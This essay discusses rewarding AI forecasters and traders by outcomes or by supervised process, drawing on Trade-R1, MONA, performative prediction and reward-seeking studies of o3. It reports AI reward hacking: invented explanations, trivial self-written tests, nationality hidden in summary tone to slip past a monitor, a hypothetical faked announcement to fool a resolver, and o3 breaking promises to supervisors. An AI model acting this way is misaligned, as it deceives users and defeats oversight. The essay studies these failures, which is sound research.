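A clean test shows whether a policy's decisions have good outcomes on average, but not whether any one decision was sensible, because a bad bet sometimes wins. Suppose a model can bet 1 unit at even odds on an event with a 40% chance, or decline to bet. Betting loses 0.2 units on average, but on 40% of such questions the event happens and every rollout that bet earns 1 unit. The update then makes all the text in those rollouts more likely, including the argument that led to the bet. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help, because the same event decides every bet.

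More questions help if they are independent. The chance that betting has made money overall is still 15% after 25 such bets, but falls to about 2% after 100.

Rare losses take much longer to average out. A policy that sells cheap insurance might have a 99% chance of gaining 1 each day and a 1% chance of losing 200. It loses about 1 a day on average, but there is a 37% chance that 100 days of training will include no losses. Averaging also works badly when the same chance events affect many cases, as with a thousand questions about one election.

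Even with unlimited data, rewarding outcomes grades only a model's decisions, not its reasons for them. Suppose a model buys the same share in two rollouts, once because the company's orders are growing and once because the share did well last year. Both rollouts get the same reward. Outcomes can distinguish the two arguments only on days when they lead to different purchases. And if the written argument has no effect on the purchase, rewarding the outcome doesn't train the model to keep the argument truthful.

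### Trade-R1 scores the argument along with the profit

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw explanations deteriorate this way when they trained Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese stocks. For each trading day from July 2024 to June 2025, the model read up to about 30,000 tokens of news and market data and chose a portfolio in one of 15 investment styles, such as seeking reliable dividends. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300 index. A year contains only about 24 non-overlapping ten-day periods, so market-wide luck had little chance to average out.

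Training on returns alone raised the hallucination rate in the model's explanations from 1.9% to 22.5%. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking and describe such models as "momentum machines" that memorize past winners and invent reasons for buying them. The scores are clear evidence that the explanations got worse, but they don't directly measure whether the model was remembering winners.

To prevent this, the team added a check on the reasoning. A program finds every mention of the chosen stocks in the prompt and keeps the passages most relevant to the model's answer. A second language model then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

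- whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- whether the evidence supports the decision

The average of the three, s, adjusts the market reward r. One version of the reward is r + 2s. The other multiplies r by (0.5 + s) after a gain and by (2 − s) after a loss. Multiplying r by s alone would have removed the penalty for a loss if the explanation was bad enough. When the team tried that, the average s was 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones.

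The second version reduces the reward for a badly argued gain, but it also favours risk. The table shows a portfolio that is equally likely to beat the index by 4 points or trail it by 4.

| Score for the argument | Reward after a gain | Reward after a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | +6 | −4 | +1 |
| s = 0 | +2 | −8 | −3 |

The portfolio has no advantage over the index, yet its average reward is +1 when the argument for it is perfect, and would be +2 if the swings were twice as large. A model can therefore gain reward by choosing volatile stocks and giving a persuasive argument for them.

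Sun and colleagues argue that the multiplier also reduces noise, because a lucky gain will get a low s. But the judge uses only evidence from before the outcome, so a well-argued bet that wins by luck still gets a high s. The team also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the multiplier on days when all eight rollouts beat the index with equally poor arguments.

The team tested the models from July to October 2025 on Chinese stocks and, without further training, on US stocks. The returns are averages over five runs.

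| Training reward | Return, China | s, China | Return, US | s, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| r + 2s | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| r multiplied | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |
| Market index | 17.9% | | 10.4% | |

In China, checking the reasoning kept the explanations grounded without visibly reducing returns. But the scores were higher partly because the model was trained on the same score. In the US, they were no better than the untrained model's, and every trained model earned less than the untrained one. The check therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage from training on returns, but not to have taught stock-picking skill that transfers to another market.

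The returns are weak evidence of skill. They cover four months of a rising market, and all five runs share the luck of those months. Both indexes had higher Sharpe ratios than any of the trained models. The last training rewards also depend on prices from early July, which is in the test period.

### The case for supervising process

Trade-R1 still depends on the outcome. In an essay for the research organisation Ought (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for supervising the process instead, which means rewarding steps for making sense before the outcome is known. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

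For a business adviser, outcome training would reward trades, product launches and hires that later proved profitable. Process training would reward advice that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged to be good before anyone knew the result. The reward then doesn't depend on the luck of a single result. Process training also works for decisions whose outcomes come too late to train on, such as a policy with effects over 30 years. Stuhlmüller and Byun's other main argument is that process training is safer, because a sufficiently capable model will learn to game any outcome measure that only approximates what people want.

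Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned part of this argument into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives each action only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the consequences, of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

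In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the team had held back. MONA used the same scores and differed only in not giving the test-writing step credit for the later success of the code. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

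MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. A forecast written in one go is also a single step, so MONA would make no difference to it, but it matters for agents that search, act and forecast in sequence. MONA also stops a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think better monitoring is enough for current systems and don't recommend MONA for them.

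### The case for outcomes

A judge of reasoning can make the same mistakes as the model it judges. If both learned from similar text that incumbents nearly always win, the judge will approve a forecast based on that belief, and only election results can correct both. In tests on Freeciv positions, language models preferred the position with the misleadingly high score, while a judge trained on replayed outcomes usually did not.

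A model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which models learned to cheat too subtly for a language-model judge to notice, or tricked the judge by impersonating it. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a model trained to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under two rewards that scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

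Even an honest judge can make the trained model worse if the judging task is too hard. When Sun and colleagues gave their judge the full prompt instead of selected passages, the trained model returned 26.5% on Chinese stocks, less than both the untrained model and the one trained on returns alone.

Defenders of process supervision reply that the judge's task should be made easier. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to divide a long task into small steps that someone can check separately, and Trade-R1 does this to a modest extent by searching for relevant passages. Rosu and Wang found that comparing two investigations of the same target was more robust than scoring each one alone, although they also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms low. To avoid teaching the model to evade its monitor, Hu and colleagues confine the updates from flagged rollouts to a separate set of parameters, which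 they delete after training. So far they have tested this only with small models and simple monitors.

Defenders of outcomes can also answer the charge of gaming with a suggestion from a reader of the Ought essay, that scarce human supervision may be better spent on specifying the outcome well than on designing a complex process. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that systems trained end to end on results replaced more structured ones in vision and language processing, and performed much better.

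The argument for rewarding outcomes is stronger for short-term forecasts, because outcomes are plentiful and a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities without anyone having to decide what good reasoning looks like. Short-term outcomes can also test the judge, since reasoning that it scores highly should lead to better results. For Trade-R1's final model, the judge's average score s was 0.975 on profitable decisions and 0.966 on losing ones, so it hardly distinguished them. A score like this can still catch invented evidence, but there is little reason to trust it as a substitute for outcomes on 30-year decisions.

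### A forecast that changes the event

Outcomes lose much of their advantage when the model can influence them. Suppose a model publishes the chance of a run on a small bank. Depositors read the forecast, and if it is p, the chance of a run becomes

q = 0.05 + 0.9p.

The average Brier reward is still −q(1 − q) − (p − q)², but q now depends on p.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Average Brier reward |
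|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | −0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 |
| 100% | 95% | −0.05 |

The only calibrated forecast is 50%, and it gets the lowest reward. A forecast of 0% nearly always leaves the bank standing and a forecast of 100% nearly always causes a run, yet both earn the same reward. The Brier score is proper only if the forecast does not affect the event.

The theory of performative prediction, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, distinguishes two goals for a forecast. A performatively stable forecast, here 50%, is the best one for the world that results from publishing it. A performatively optimal forecast scores best when its effect on the world is taken into account, and here both 0% and 100% are optimal.

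The goal that training moves towards depends on how the rollouts get their outcomes. Suppose the bank's website shows a forecast of 70% from a separate copy of the model, and eight training rollouts are scored on what happens next. None of the eight can affect the depositors, so the best answer is 68%, the chance of a run given the published forecast. If the developers then publish 68%, the chance falls to about 66%, and repeated rounds slowly bring the forecast down to 50%.

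Now suppose that each rollout has its own simulated depositors, who read its forecast. A forecast of 80% gets an average reward of −0.18 and one of 60% gets −0.24, so training favours the more alarming forecast and pushes forecasts towards 100%. A simulator that lets each rollout affect its own outcome can therefore train a model to steer people. Developers can produce the same effect by hand by running several public forecasters and keeping the one with the best score.

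This suggests keeping training forecasts private, or at least scoring them on events they cannot affect. That isn't possible for decisions, since their purpose is to affect what happens.

### Influencing the resolver, and harms outside the measure

An agent can also change the recorded outcome without changing the event. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of announcing a merger this month, and the resolver will search the web to find out whether it did. An honest forecast of 70% earns −0.21 on average. If the agent instead posts a convincing false announcement and forecasts 100%, it earns 0. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al.) hides the forecast from the resolver, but that would not prevent this, because the resolver still reads the false page.

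The test-writing experiment in *MONA* is a close parallel because the model wrote part of its own evaluation. MONA would give the posting step no credit for the resolver's later verdict. A simpler protection is to give the agent read-only tools and have the resolver use sources the agent cannot edit.

A correct measurement can still leave out a harm. Farquhar and colleagues built a loan task in which the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model first had to rewrite the application without the nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

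With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was favourable, citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio." When the team changed only the nationality, to English, the summary became unfavourable, citing "very little disposable income." The monitor penalised almost nothing. The decisions were nearly perfect by the measured outcome, which included no penalty for discrimination.

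Luck matters less as cases accumulate, but discrimination consistently raised the reward, so more cases would only reinforce it more reliably. Models trained with MONA did about as well as they could without using nationality.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the score of that decision served as the summary's approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Training signals from replays in a simulator have a similar weakness. They measure a decision's consequences more accurately than a judge's opinion can, but they also reward any harmful method that achieves a good score.

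### Do models learn to seek reward?

A model can hack its reward without knowing that a reward exists, as the boat in a well-known racing experiment did when it spun in circles to collect points. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that reasons about what would bring high reward and acts accordingly. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming task because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

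The two motives are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore set them against each other in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how the two copies then write code shows whose preference has more influence.

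Both preferences have to change together, because if the documents described only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users want the same thing. The team also kept the claims out of the prompt, where a model might realise it was being tested. To check the method, they applied it to three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

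They then tested several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between the other parties changed little.

In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

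| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A good score on an ordinary honesty test could therefore reflect only what the model believes about the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack its rewards, where the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

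This is good evidence that the late o3 version responded to beliefs about its grader, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect. The trend comes from one training run, and its strength varied between evaluations. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or the training.

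One proposed explanation is the variety of training tasks. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that with enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and reinforcement-learning setups.

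### From coding tasks to forecasts

The o3 experiments used mainly coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested, so applying the results to forecasting or trading takes some inference. If varied training causes reward-seeking, training on a single kind of question should encourage it less than the broad training of a frontier model does. But developers often start from a model that has already had broad training, which may have made it seek reward.

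A forecaster that seeks reward would also be hard to notice. With a proper scoring rule and an accurate resolver, reporting the true probability earns the most reward, so a reward-seeker would make the same forecasts as an honest model. Developers can distinguish the two when the resolver is wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a ceasefire has a 40% chance, but the resolver also counts vague announcements, which raises the chance of a recorded "yes" to 55%. Training on these records pushes any model towards 55%, whatever its motive. If the developers then tell the model that they have replaced the resolver, a reward-seeker will change its forecast at once, while a model that has learned a high base rate will not.

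Højmark and colleagues' method could directly test whether a model's forecasts follow the resolver's criterion or the users'. One copy of the model would learn from documents that the resolver counts any announced ceasefire and that users care only about ceasefires that last a week. The other would learn the reverse. Both would then forecast the same loosely worded questions, and the difference between their answers would show which criterion the forecasts follow.
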